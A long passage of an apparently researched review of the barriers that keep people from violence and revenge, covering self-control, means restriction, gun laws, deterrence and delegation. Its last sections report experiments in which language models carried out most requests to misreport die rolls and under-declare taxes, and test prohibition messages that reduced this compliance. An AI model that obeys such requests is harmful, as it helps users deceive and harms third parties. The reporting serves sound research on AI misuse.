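The figure would not prove much even if it were right. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall could have interviewed most soldiers about only one battle, so he could not have known whether the same men held their fire every time or different men did so on different days. Soldiers might also have held their fire because they were terrified or exhausted, had no target, or had orders to wait. The Canadian army trained its infantry not to fire until it would be effective. When its officers commented on the volume of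 rifle fire in wartime questionnaires, they typically complained of too much and never of too little.

*Fear, loathing, and moral qualms on the battlefield* (2019) disputes both Collins and the older claim. It argues from modern wars that soldiers may hesitate before their first killing but then find it easier, and that their qualms mostly come after the war. If so, any resistance soldiers feel is weak and wears off with practice. But soldiers act under orders and under fire, and the employee does not, so their behaviour is a poor guide to his.

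### Self-control

Eli Finkel, a psychologist who studies violence between partners, treats it as ordinary for someone to badly want to hit another person and hold back. His model has three parts. *The I3 Model* (Finkel and Hall, 2017) illustrates them with the night in 1947 when the writer Arthur Koestler threw a glass at Jean-Paul Sartre's head. Instigation is the immediate provocation, here Sartre's attempt to seduce Koestler's wife. Impellance is anything that makes a person react more strongly to the provocation, such as the hours of political argument beforehand. Inhibition is whatever helps a person override the urge, and Koestler had weakened his by drinking. Finkel and Hall expect aggression to be most likely when instigation and impellance are strong and inhibition is weak.

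*Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* (Finkel, 2008) describes several tests of whether inhibition matters. In one, 81 people recalled their most serious fight with their current partner. They rated how tempted they had been to do various violent things and how far they had acted on each temptation. The temptation was clearly stronger than the behaviour. In another, 813 adolescents reported on their self-control and any violence towards a partner. Those with low self-control were more violent over the following year, even after the researchers adjusted for violence in the year before.

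The experiment most relevant to a person with a grudge tested the effect of a short delay. Finkel's team asked 46 people in relationships to listen to recordings and imagine overhearing their partner flirt with someone or criticise them to a stranger. Half had to speak their thoughts as soon as each segment stopped, and half waited ten seconds first. Those who waited expressed significantly less aggression. Ten seconds gives people no new information and hardly any time to calm down, so the delay probably works by letting them think. But the scenes were imaginary, and a delay that makes people speak less aggressively won't necessarily keep them from acting on a grudge.

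It is also difficult to show that self-control is what stops people from acting. A person with "low self-control" may have an ordinary ability to restrain himself but unusually strong urges. Finkel and Hall concede that, for most of the factors they study, researchers cannot yet distinguish weak restraint from strong urges. They describe a randomised experiment in which people took either an antidepressant that raises serotonin or a placebo, and then gave what they thought were electric shocks to an opponent. The most intense shocks came from aggressive people who had taken the placebo and had received strong shocks themselves. The drug may have helped the others hold back, or it may have made them less angry.

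The Zurich study raises the same doubt. Eisner and colleagues found that boys with low self-control at age 11 had more violent thoughts as young men, with an association of 0.39. When they accounted for how aggressive the boys already were, the association fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant.

Another reason not to rely on self-control is that it is most useful against sudden urges. A man who plans revenge over several weeks needs some patience and discipline, so good self-control could even help him carry out the plan.

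### Moral rules and excuses

Many people may have no violent urge to control. Per-Olof Wikström, a criminologist at Cambridge, argues in his situational action theory that violence never occurs to most people as something they might do, so they don't weigh it up and reject it. According to the University of Cambridge's outline of the theory, a temptation or provocation first gets a person's attention. His moral rules and those of the people and place around him then filter the actions he sees as open to him. Self-control and fear of punishment matter only if violence gets through this filter and he is undecided about it.

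The employee's daydream about hitting his manager is compatible with the theory, because a person can picture an act in detail without considering it a real option. In the survey of Chinese pupils, far fewer had planned a murder than had thought about one. This fits the theory well, but it could also be explained by pupils considering killing someone and then deciding it was wrong or losing interest.

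Wikström and Finkel disagree about whether violence occurs to most people when someone provokes them. Finkel's volunteers remembered wanting to hurt their partners and holding back, which suggests that it does. However, the researchers asked about the worst fight of the relationship and gave the volunteers a list of violent acts to rate. People may often override an urge to hurt someone during a furious argument and still never consider a planned attack on a colleague.

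Researchers have found Wikström's theory hard to test because they need to know who offends, in what setting and when, and also how that person decided. *Peeking into the Black Box of Offender Decision-Making* notes that most studies have neither kind of information. Some researchers use invented situations instead. For example, Pauwels (2018) gave people randomised scenarios in *Analysing the perception–choice process in Situational Action Theory* to examine how they come to see breaking the law as an option and then choose it. But what people say they would do after an imaginary insult may differ from what they do after a real one. A research programme described in Malmö University's *When violence becomes an acceptable action alternative* is testing the theory in three long-term European studies of young people, but it runs until the end of 2027.

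Moral rules are also easier to get round than they look. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm while still thinking of themselves as decent. They may tell themselves that the act serves justice, give it a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They may hold a superior or a group responsible, play down the injury, think of the victim as less than human, or decide that the victim brought it on himself. Someone with a grudge already blames the victim. The employee can still believe that it is wrong to ruin an innocent man, because he doesn't think his manager is innocent.

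Children in Zurich who found violence easy to excuse at age 11 tended to have more violent thoughts between 17 and 24. The association was 0.37 for boys and 0.13 for girls. This modestly supports Bandura, though it concerns violent thoughts rather than violent acts. Eisner and colleagues treat such excuses as one component of a child's general aggressiveness, so the excuses may have had no effect of their own. People also make excuses after hurting someone, so excuses and violence could be linked even if excuses never cause violence.

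### The fading of anger and the disappointment of revenge

Anger tends to fade when people have something else to think about. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) found this while testing whether revenge makes people feel better. Students played a computer game in groups of four. Each player chose how much money to put into a common pot, and the experimenters added 40% and divided the total equally. One player, actually a computer program, urged everyone to contribute and then stopped contributing. That player finished with $5.59, while the students earned $2.51 on average.

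After the game, the experimenters told some students that they could anonymously fine any player, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took away. Fourteen out of 15 fined the cheat. Other students never learned that fines were possible. Both groups rated their mood and how much they were thinking about the cheat, spent ten minutes describing a typical day, and then gave the same ratings again.

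| Average on a seven-point scale | Could punish | Had no chance to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the cheat, straight after | 6.07 | 5.73 |
| Thinking about the cheat, ten minutes later | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| Mood across both times (higher is better) | 3.52 | 4.79 |

Both groups thought about the cheat less as time passed, but the students who could punish her took longer to forget her and felt worse. Yet they all believed they would have felt even worse without the chance to punish. In a second study, 98 students who only imagined the game made the same mistake. They predicted a better average mood if they punished the cheat themselves (4.33) than if nobody did (2.36).

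A third experiment, with 75 students, added a group who saw another player impose the fine. Their average mood was 4.33, compared with 3.74 for those who could punish and 4.58 for those who never heard of punishment. Watching someone else take revenge therefore didn't clearly worsen or improve mood. This is relevant to whether people find it easier to order harm than to do it themselves, although these students had not asked anyone to act for them.

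These experiments had about 15 people per group and very little money at stake. They also compared people who took revenge with people who had never thought of it. The employee knows he could retaliate, so holding back might bother him in a way it could not bother students who did not know they could impose a fine.

Other researchers have found that revenge can bring some satisfaction. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes a 2008 study by Arlene Stillwell and colleagues in which people who did not retaliate after a provocation felt angrier. It also describes a 2009 finding by Gollwitzer and Denzler that revenge quietened aggressive thoughts, but only under certain conditions. To reconcile the results, In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* suggests that revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour while making people feel worse.

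Whichever account is right, disappointment after revenge comes too late to stop someone from taking it the first time. Only how he expects to feel can stop him, and most people expect to feel better. *What Does Revenge Want?* (McCullough, 2015) compares successful revenge to winning the Super Bowl. Carlsmith's team describes an experiment by Bushman and colleagues in which angry people who believed in letting off steam were more aggressive than those who did not. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them a pill that supposedly froze their mood. People seem to hold back more readily when they expect to gain nothing from lashing out.

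A person who forgives no longer wants to get even and may feel some goodwill towards the offender, whereas someone who has only calmed down can become furious again at the next reminder. McCullough argues that the purpose of revenge is to deter, and that institutions could satisfy the desire for it in other ways. If so, the employee might let go of his grudge after a disciplinary hearing, or after an apology that convinced him the offence would not happen again.

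The students' behavior in the investment game is hard to explain on this view. They paid to punish the cheat anonymously after the last round, when they had no further dealings with her to protect. McCullough could reply that the desire for revenge developed among people who met repeatedly and still arises when they will not meet again. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

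The fading of anger is probably a strong barrier to impulsive violence but a weaker one to planned revenge, because a grudge has already outlasted the first anger. The survey of American adults also suggested that some people's thoughts of shooting someone may keep returning.

### Does fantasy relieve anger or rehearse violence?

Violent fantasies probably don't hold people back by relieving their anger. Early psychologists thought of anger as pressure that builds up until a person releases it, and many people still believe this. The best-known test is an experiment that Brad Bushman published in 2002, which Carlsmith and colleagues summarise. A fellow student insulted the participants' essays, and some participants then hit a punching bag. Afterwards they played a game in which they could blast the other student with unpleasant noise. Those who had hit the bag were more aggressive than those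 who had done nothing, the Association for Psychological Science notes, and those who had pictured the other student while hitting it were the most aggressive.

This is good evidence against venting as a remedy. It is less conclusive about fantasy, because the participants punched a bag as well as imagining a person. The exercise may have left them worked up, or hitting the bag may have made aggression seem acceptable.

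Some evidence suggests that imagining violence is instead a way of rehearsing it. As the previous section mentioned, people who mentally rehearse aggressive scenes are more violent later. The students in the investment game also stayed in a low mood partly because they kept thinking about the cheat. But aggressive people may simply be more prone to both imagining violence and committing it, and fantasies of killing are too common for an occasional one to have much effect.

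There is better evidence that brooding keeps anger going than that violent fantasies relieve anger or prepare someone to act. Someone who has a single fantasy about hurting his manager probably hasn't become safer or much more dangerous, but replaying it every night may keep his anger from fading.

### Friends, relatives and bystanders

Strangers often step into public disputes. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied 93 security-camera recordings from several countries, in which 417 of 1,053 bystanders (about 40%) intervened. Those who did were rarely physically harmed. This is some of the best evidence on any social barrier because it comes from real conflicts and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

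Bystanders who intervene in a fight can make it worse. Mark Levine and colleagues, in a manuscript on a University of Cambridge website, analysed 42 episodes of violence in British nightlife areas and recorded both escalating and de-escalating acts by bystanders. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists*, which uses recordings from Amsterdam, reports that people who intervene tend to match the aggression of the person they are dealing with. In the fight that Weenink and colleagues describe, the onlookers cheered and some kicked the victim.

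Bystanders can also help after a fight. In *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights*, Pighini, Norscia and colleagues (2026) study friendly contact afterwards and see bystanders as potentially useful for managing conflict. This could matter for grudges, since a fight that ends badly gives both sides a reason to continue it later. None of these recordings can show how many fights would have got worse without a bystander, because people choose when to step in and probably avoid the most dangerous disputes.

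Street cameras also can't record what happens at home, such as a sister talking her brother out of violence. Friends and relatives can hear about a grudge long before an attack, so they have more time than a bystander to calm the person, remove him from the situation or warn someone. They are also best placed to notice that he has changed. But their successes are rarely recorded, because if a friend persuades him to drop his plan, no attack occurs and nobody investigates why. Studies of completed attacks can count the warnings that people missed or ignored, but not the ones that worked.

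The indirect evidence is mixed. Boys in Zurich who had a poor relationship with their teacher, or whom teachers saw as isolated, had more violent thoughts as young men. These associations weakened but did not disappear when Eisner and colleagues accounted for earlier aggressiveness. Among the Chinese pupils, those with several friends had fewer thoughts of murder but prepared for it more. Friends can share and encourage a grudge, and some would never report a person they are loyal to.

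### Which barriers have the best evidence?

The ranking below is a judgement of how good the evidence is that each barrier restrains people, not of how much violence each one prevents.

| Barrier, from strongest evidence to weakest | Basis | Must the person be at the scene? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control and delay | One-year follow-up and a small experiment, but strong urges are hard to separate from weak restraint | No |
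| Intervention by bystanders | Recordings of real conflicts, but some bystanders make them worse | Yes |
| Fading of anger | Laboratory measurements over ten minutes, with little at stake | No |
| Aversion to the violent act | A controlled experiment that measured discomfort, not restraint | Yes |
| Moral rules | Plausible theory and scenario studies, with few direct tests | No |
| Tension and fear in a confrontation | Photographs and videos, with conflicting interpretations | Yes |
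| Friends and relatives who calm or report | Mostly indirect evidence | No, but they must know about the grudge |

Moral rules may well matter more than their place in the table suggests. If they work as Wikström believes, they keep most people from ever intending to commit violence, which leaves researchers almost nothing to observe.

An employee who tries to ruin his manager from his home computer does not have to face the manager, will not meet a bystander and makes no movement that feels violent. He can still calm down, reconsider or decide that it would be wrong. His friends can help only if he tells them or they notice something.

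## How much do effort, access to weapons and fear of being caught matter?

When one way of doing harm is blocked, a determined person may switch to another method, target or time, which is called displacement. If displacement were complete, making harm harder would protect nobody, and an AI agent that made it easier would do little damage. Researchers can't randomly assign access to weapons to measure displacement, so they look for natural experiments, in which a law or a new technology changed how easy an act was without giving people a new reason to want to do it.

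The clearest results come from decades of research on means restriction in suicide prevention. Means restriction is preventing harm by making a method harder to get or use, without changing anyone's wishes.

### Domestic gas in Britain

In the 1950s, the gas that British households used for cooking and heating contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Half of all suicides in England and Wales in 1958 were by gas. During the 1960s, suppliers began to make gas from oil instead of coal, which made it less poisonous. They did this to cut costs, not to prevent suicide. For the same reason, they then replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide.

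*Opportunity Makes the Thief*, by the criminologists Felson and Clarke (1998), lists the number of suicides for each year. The last column is the total minus gas suicides.

| England and Wales | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1964 | 5,566 | 2,088 | 3,478 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
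| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

The total number of suicides fell by 35% between 1963 and 1975, while suicide was generally rising elsewhere in Europe. But 1963 was the peak year, and between 1958 and 1977 the number fell by only 26%.

Suicides by other methods rose by 1,275 between 1958 and 1977, nearly half as much as gas suicides fell. Most of that rise probably wasn't due to people switching from gas, because more than half of it came before 1964, when gas suicides had barely begun to fall. Between 1964 and 1970, gas suicides fell by 1,577 and suicides by other methods did not rise.

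Some people probably did switch methods. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups, and *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that switching in England and Wales was most apparent among women and younger men. Unemployment may explain part of the rise. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980, although any two trends that rise over the same period will be correlated.

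Felson and Clarke suggest why more people did not switch to another method. Gas was already in most homes, while the alternatives took more preparation or courage, or repelled people. Many suicide attempts are also impulsive, so a person who has to find another method may no longer want to die by the time he finds one.

### Other countries and methods

The British result is unusually clear. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 countries that made domestic gas safer. Gas suicides fell in all of them, but suicides by other methods rose in eight.

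In the Netherlands, total suicides rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973, even though gas suicides almost disappeared. Gas suicides fell by about 14 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by 34 per million, so switching can't be the main reason for the rise. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, that would explain only two-fifths of the increase in other methods. Scotland is harder to interpret, because the rise in other methods there was about three-quarters as large as the fall in gas suicides. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), argue that in both countries other suicides happened to be rising at the time and hid the benefit of safer gas. They may be right, but someone who expected complete displacement could take the Scottish figures as evidence that people switched methods.

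Lim and colleagues also looked for switching across 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines. If people always switched, each fall in suicides by the restricted poison would come with an equal rise in suicides by other methods, giving a slope of −1 between the two changes. The slope was −0.06, not significantly different from zero. However, suicides by other methods rose and fell so much for unrelated reasons that this test could have missed some switching.

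Barriers on bridges offer a more direct measure of displacement, where people blocked at one site go to another. Lim and colleagues cite research in which deaths fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at nearby sites without them, for a net fall of 28%.

Restrictions seem to help more when they cover a common method more completely. Bans on dangerous pesticides reduced suicides more reliably than rules that let licensed users keep buying them. In Sri Lanka, where pesticide poisoning was common, the overall suicide rate fell by more than half between 1995 and 2005 after a series of bans. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) assessed 20 reviews covering 179 studies, and rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. It found strong effects for barriers and pesticide bans, but only small and uncertain effects for gun restrictions.

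An AI agent would lower a barrier, so what happens when a method becomes easier also matters. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which a new method of suicide spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Overall suicide rates generally rose as well, by amounts that varied with the period and the method. This suggests that the new methods did not simply replace old ones, as they would have if determined people always found a way.

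### What this implies for violence against others

Inconvenience has kept many people from killing themselves, even though suicide is about as serious a decision as a person can make. It has very likely kept some people from attacking others too.

But we can't assume the effect is the same size for attacks on other people as it is for suicide. Suppliers could remove a deadly poison from every kitchen, whereas the employee with a grudge will always have his fists and a kitchen knife. A suicidal crisis may pass in hours, while his grudge has already lasted for weeks. However, the choice of weapon may matter more in an attack, because the manager can resist.

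### The weapon at hand

In the 1960s, the American legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared fatal and non-fatal attacks in Chicago police records. He found that gun attacks killed the victim about five times as often as knife attacks, although both kinds of attack arose in similar ways, typically from arguments. Zimring concluded that many attackers have no settled intention to kill. They are angry and use whatever is within reach, so the weapon strongly affects whether the victim dies.

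A study Zimring published in 1972 compared gun attacks with each other and found that those with more powerful guns were more often fatal. Few people in the middle of a quarrel pick a gun's calibre to match how much they want someone dead, so the finding makes it less plausible that gun attacks are deadlier only because people who really mean to kill choose guns. It doesn't rule out that explanation, since a more committed attacker might own a more powerful gun.

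Clarke makes a similar argument from national statistics in a 2012 paper. In the mid-1980s, the homicide rate in the United States was eight times that of England and Wales, while rates of most other crimes differed little. Clarke attributes the gap in homicide to gun ownership. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because the two countries differ in many other ways, but it counts against the idea that Americans were simply more criminal.

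If Zimring is right, making guns scarcer could save lives even if people stayed just as angry and fought just as often.

### Waiting periods for handguns

A waiting period is a legal delay, usually of a few days, between buying a gun and receiving it. The delay may give a violent intention time to pass. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tested this using every change in US state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted waiting periods with the change elsewhere. Their model adjusted for lasting differences in violence between states, national changes from year to year, background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption, age and other factors.

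Waiting periods for buying guns were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so there was no sign that people switched to other methods. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11%, but this result disappeared when the analysis accounted for each state's own long-term trend.

A state that adopts a waiting period may also be tackling violence in other ways. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that in 1994 imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not had one. The estimate was again 17%. The Brady Act also supplied many of the law changes in the longer analysis, so the second estimate is not independent confirmation of the first. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for every difference between states, such as policing and drug use, both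 of which changed a great deal in the 1990s.

An earlier study of the Brady Act by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues say that it misclassified some states, and their list differs for 16 states. After the new result, Cook told Pacific Standard that the evidence deserved "a B or B-plus" (*New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*).

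The 17% figure also seems high for a simpler reason. A waiting period delays only people who are buying a gun legally, so it doesn't affect someone who already owns one or buys one illegally. For the estimate to be right, about one gun killing in six would have to depend on a recent legal purchase by the killer or someone who supplied him.

A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), found less benefit from waiting periods. It estimated how gun laws affect deaths from the fifth year after a state adopts them. With waiting periods, the gun homicide rate was 0.99 times what it would otherwise have been (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). The earlier estimate of a 17% reduction would be 0.83, which is outside that range. Both results could be correct if the effect fades after a few years, but the earlier estimate was more likely too high.

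In January, RAND (2026), an American research organisation, published the fifth edition of its review of gun-law studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides. This is odd, because a delay in buying guns should reduce total homicides only by reducing gun homicides. Waiting periods probably prevent some killings, but nobody knows how many.

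Requiring a permit to buy a gun may prevent more homicides than requiring only a background check, which takes no effort from the buyer. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states and found fewer gun homicides where buyers needed a permit, but not where the law required only a background check. States that require permits may differ from the others in ways the comparison missed.

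### Court orders that remove guns

Unlike a waiting period, which applies to every buyer even though most mean no harm, an extreme risk protection order applies to one person. This civil order temporarily bars someone from having or buying guns because a judge considers him a danger to himself or others. *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders* reports that 22 states, Washington D.C. and the U.S. Virgin Islands allow such orders. In California, police officers, close relatives, roommates, partners and some colleagues can ask for one. A temporary order lasts 21 days, and after a hearing a judge can extend it for up to five years. If the employee owned a gun and his sister noticed that he spoke of nothing but his manager, she could ask for an order as well as trying to talk him down.

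The evidence on suicide is encouraging. In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) compared counties in four states that passed these laws between 2018 and 2020 with counties in eight states that had none. They estimated that the laws prevented 675 gun suicides, with no measurable increase in suicides by other methods. RAND, however, rates the evidence as limited, partly because most of the laws are new.

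There is much less evidence on homicide, and it conflicts. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study of two early laws that let police seize guns. The study compared each state with a blend of other states that had similar homicide rates before the law. Homicide fell in Connecticut after its law, but gun homicide rose in Indiana. Seizing guns from dangerous people seems unlikely to cause more shootings, so something else probably changed in Indiana, and the same could be true of Connecticut.

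There is better evidence for gun bans on people under domestic violence restraining orders. RAND finds moderate evidence that these bans reduce killings of partners, and stronger evidence where the law also makes people hand over the guns they already have. In these cases, a court has already identified the dangerous person and the likely victim. But someone with a private grudge against a colleague may never have come to a court's attention.

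### Opportunity and displacement

In 1979, the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a crime can happen only when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place and nobody there would prevent it. Their routine activity approach implies that crime can rise even if no one becomes more inclined to commit it. For example, burglary increased in the 1960s and 1970s as more homes stood empty during the day and televisions became light enough to carry.

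Clarke developed a related approach, situational crime prevention, at the British Home Office. It aims to make each kind of crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or more difficult to excuse, rather than to change offenders' characters. Critics objected that offenders would switch to other targets. For car theft, whether they did depended on how many cars the measure covered. When England required steering locks only on new cars, thieves moved to older ones. West Germany required them on every car, and thefts fell and stayed down.

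Helmet laws had a similar effect by accident. After Germany began enforcing its law in the 1980s, motorcycle thefts fell sharply, apparently because most had been unplanned and a thief riding without a helmet was easy to spot. There was little sign that thieves took cars or bicycles instead. Thieves could have avoided standing out by bringing a helmet, but many evidently did not bother.

Clarke also cites a review of 102 evaluations of situational prevention. In 68 of them, the evaluators found no displacement, and where they did find it, it was never complete. In 39 evaluations, crime also fell outside the area or period that the measure covered. However, evaluators usually look for displacement near the original crime, so they can miss an offender who moves further away or changes to a very different offence. Many of the best-known examples also concern theft or fraud, where an offender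 who wants money can give up on one target without much regret. The findings may therefore apply less well to the employee, who wants to hurt one particular man.

The employee's grudge against his manager could make displacement more or less likely. He won't settle for a different victim, which removes one way around an obstacle. But he might well switch to a different method, and may try to get his manager fired if he can't safely hit him.

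Felson and Clarke argue that opportunity matters for violence too. Fights are more common in large pubs where young male strangers keep jostling each other, especially when the staff are inexperienced. They also report that obscene and threatening phone calls in the United States fell once people could see who was calling. This measure worked by taking away the caller's anonymity. The calls are closer than pub fights to what a person could do with an AI agent, because the caller threatens someone from a distance.

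Clarke goes further and claims that easy opportunities can draw in people who had no inclination to offend, though he concedes that the evidence needs strengthening. An American experiment in the 1920s gives his claim some support. Researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal coins, and only a few resisted every temptation. In a later experiment, people who found stamped letters in the street were less likely to post those with money inside. So an easy opportunity can lead people to act on a weak wish when the act is petty. These experiments are weak evidence about murder, which most people's moral rules forbid far more strongly, but sending a few anonymous messages about a hated manager might feel closer to petty theft.

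### The chance of being caught

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a 10% chance of five years in prison deters more than a 5% chance of ten years. A simple theory that multiplies the chance of punishment by its severity would predict that they deter equally, since both come to half a year on average.

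There are plausible reasons why the risk of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Prison is in the future, and people often care less about distant consequences than immediate ones. Someone who is sure he won't be caught has no reason to care whether the sentence is five years or ten. Felson and Clarke add that offenders tend to think more about whether somebody will stop them on the spot than about eventual punishment. An arrested person can also lose his job and reputation before any court has sentenced him. Severity still matters, since even certain capture would deter few people if nothing happened afterwards.

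The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, says scientists have found no evidence that tougher prison conditions make former prisoners less likely to offend again. The institute also says prison may make reoffending more likely.

A high rate of detection does little to deter people who don't know about it. The employee would expect the police to identify him if he attacked his manager in the office, but he might think an anonymous accusation carried almost no risk, even if investigators could easily trace it.

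Fear of capture should also matter less to people who expect to die in the attack or intend to surrender afterwards, because they have already accepted being killed or punished. Researchers have little direct evidence on such people, so this rests mainly on the logic of deterrence. They may still be put off by the risk of being stopped beforehand, for example by a locked door or the thought that a colleague will report them first.

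### Which kinds of violence respond to obstacles?

Obstacles work best when the urge is brief and the person doesn't yet have what he needs. This is true of many suicidal crises, and of a furious man who would have to buy a gun. If he already has a gun, a waiting period makes no difference, but an order to remove it could.

Effort and punishment have little effect on whether a sudden fight starts, but the weapon within reach strongly affects whether someone dies.

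Someone who plans revenge over several weeks can wait out a five-day delay. Repeated obstacles are more likely to stop him, because each new task gives him another chance to give up. So is the fear of being caught, because he has time to think about it. Natural experiments offer the least guidance on this kind of violence. Homicide statistics rarely separate planned killings from impulsive ones, so researchers can't tell which kind a law prevented.

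Practical obstacles may still stop people who expect to die, even though they are probably the hardest to deter. The people saved by Britain's switch to safer gas had also been willing to die, and many of them did not look for another way to kill themselves.

Anonymous threats and false accusations may be the acts most affected by both effort and the risk of being caught. They take time and persistence, and the person making them usually has a job and a reputation to lose. The evidence on phone calls also suggests that many people stop once they can no longer hide who they are.

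## Is harm easier to order than to do?

The employee with a grudge could delegate the harm by getting another person or a machine to hurt his manager. This may spare him some guilt, because he neither faces the manager nor does anything that feels violent. But a human accomplice may refuse, tell a friend, bungle the job or go to the police. An AI agent could spare him the guilt without the risks of a human accomplice, if it does what he asks.

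### Helping to give electric shocks

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the standard version, he screamed from the next room, and 25 of 40 volunteers still went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's 23 versions. In the version closest to delegation, the volunteer only read out the questions while a second person, secretly working with Milgram, gave the shocks. This time 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. The second person's example may account for some of the increase. But when volunteers gave the shocks themselves while two such people urged them on, only 29 of 40 continued to the end, so leaving the switch to someone else probably made a difference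 too. Closeness to the victim had the opposite effect. When volunteers had to hold his hand to the shock plate, only 12 of 40 continued to the end.

However, these volunteers were following the experimenter's orders. When volunteers could choose the strength of the shocks, only one in 40 used the maximum. Milgram's results are therefore better evidence that people will help with harm someone else has ordered than that they will order it themselves. They also suggest that seeing others refuse can encourage people to do the same, since only four of 40 volunteers continued after two people posing as volunteers had refused. Many participants doubted that the shocks were real, though, and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published procedure allowed.

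### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the first experiment, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three ways to instruct a machine to report for them.

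| How people took part | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the example data that trained the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to describe the lie, the more of them cheated. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's moral discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a machine to report a die roll of one as a six knows he is lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can get it to misreport rolls without explicitly telling it to.

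A second experiment gave 801 people similar tasks, but let those with a machine decide whether to use it. Those who used it were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment. About half chose the machine, whichever way they had to instruct it, so people did not seem to seek out the methods that made cheating more comfortable.

The stakes were tiny. An honest player could expect about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six got 60. A person who set the dial halfway may not have thought of it as cheating. But changing the labels on the dial made little difference, and the results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

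The third experiment is more relevant to AI agents, which now take instructions in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people had to state explicit rules. There was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. They could have written instructions as vague as a dial setting, but most evidently did not. But people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

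### Human agents refused more often

The larger difference was in what the agents did. Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for following them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release, these people obeyed 42% of the requests for full cheating, while the language model GPT-4 obeyed 93%. The machines still complied when they received the instructions meant for humans, so the wording does not explain the gap. In further tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

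The researchers then wrote three messages meant to make the models refuse: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm are wrong, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or directly after the user's request. The flat ban after the request worked best and cut the odds of compliance by about 99%. Only GPT-4, the oldest model, usually refused under all six combinations of message and placement. This is discouraging for AI companies because they can easily give every model a general warning, but to write specific bans they have to foresee each kind of misuse.

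A fourth experiment replaced the die with a tax return. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as tax. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of it and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Human agents obeyed 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. The flat ban again worked best, while the specific reminder in the standing instructions had no significant effect.

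All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, and found that they were more honest when they reasoned before answering. But it gave them moral dilemmas and did not test whether they obey a user who wants to cheat. The compliance rates are therefore an outdated guide to today's AI systems, and they were never a guide to violent requests, which companies specifically train their models to refuse. The findings about people are less likely to have changed.

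### Guilt and blame when a machine acts

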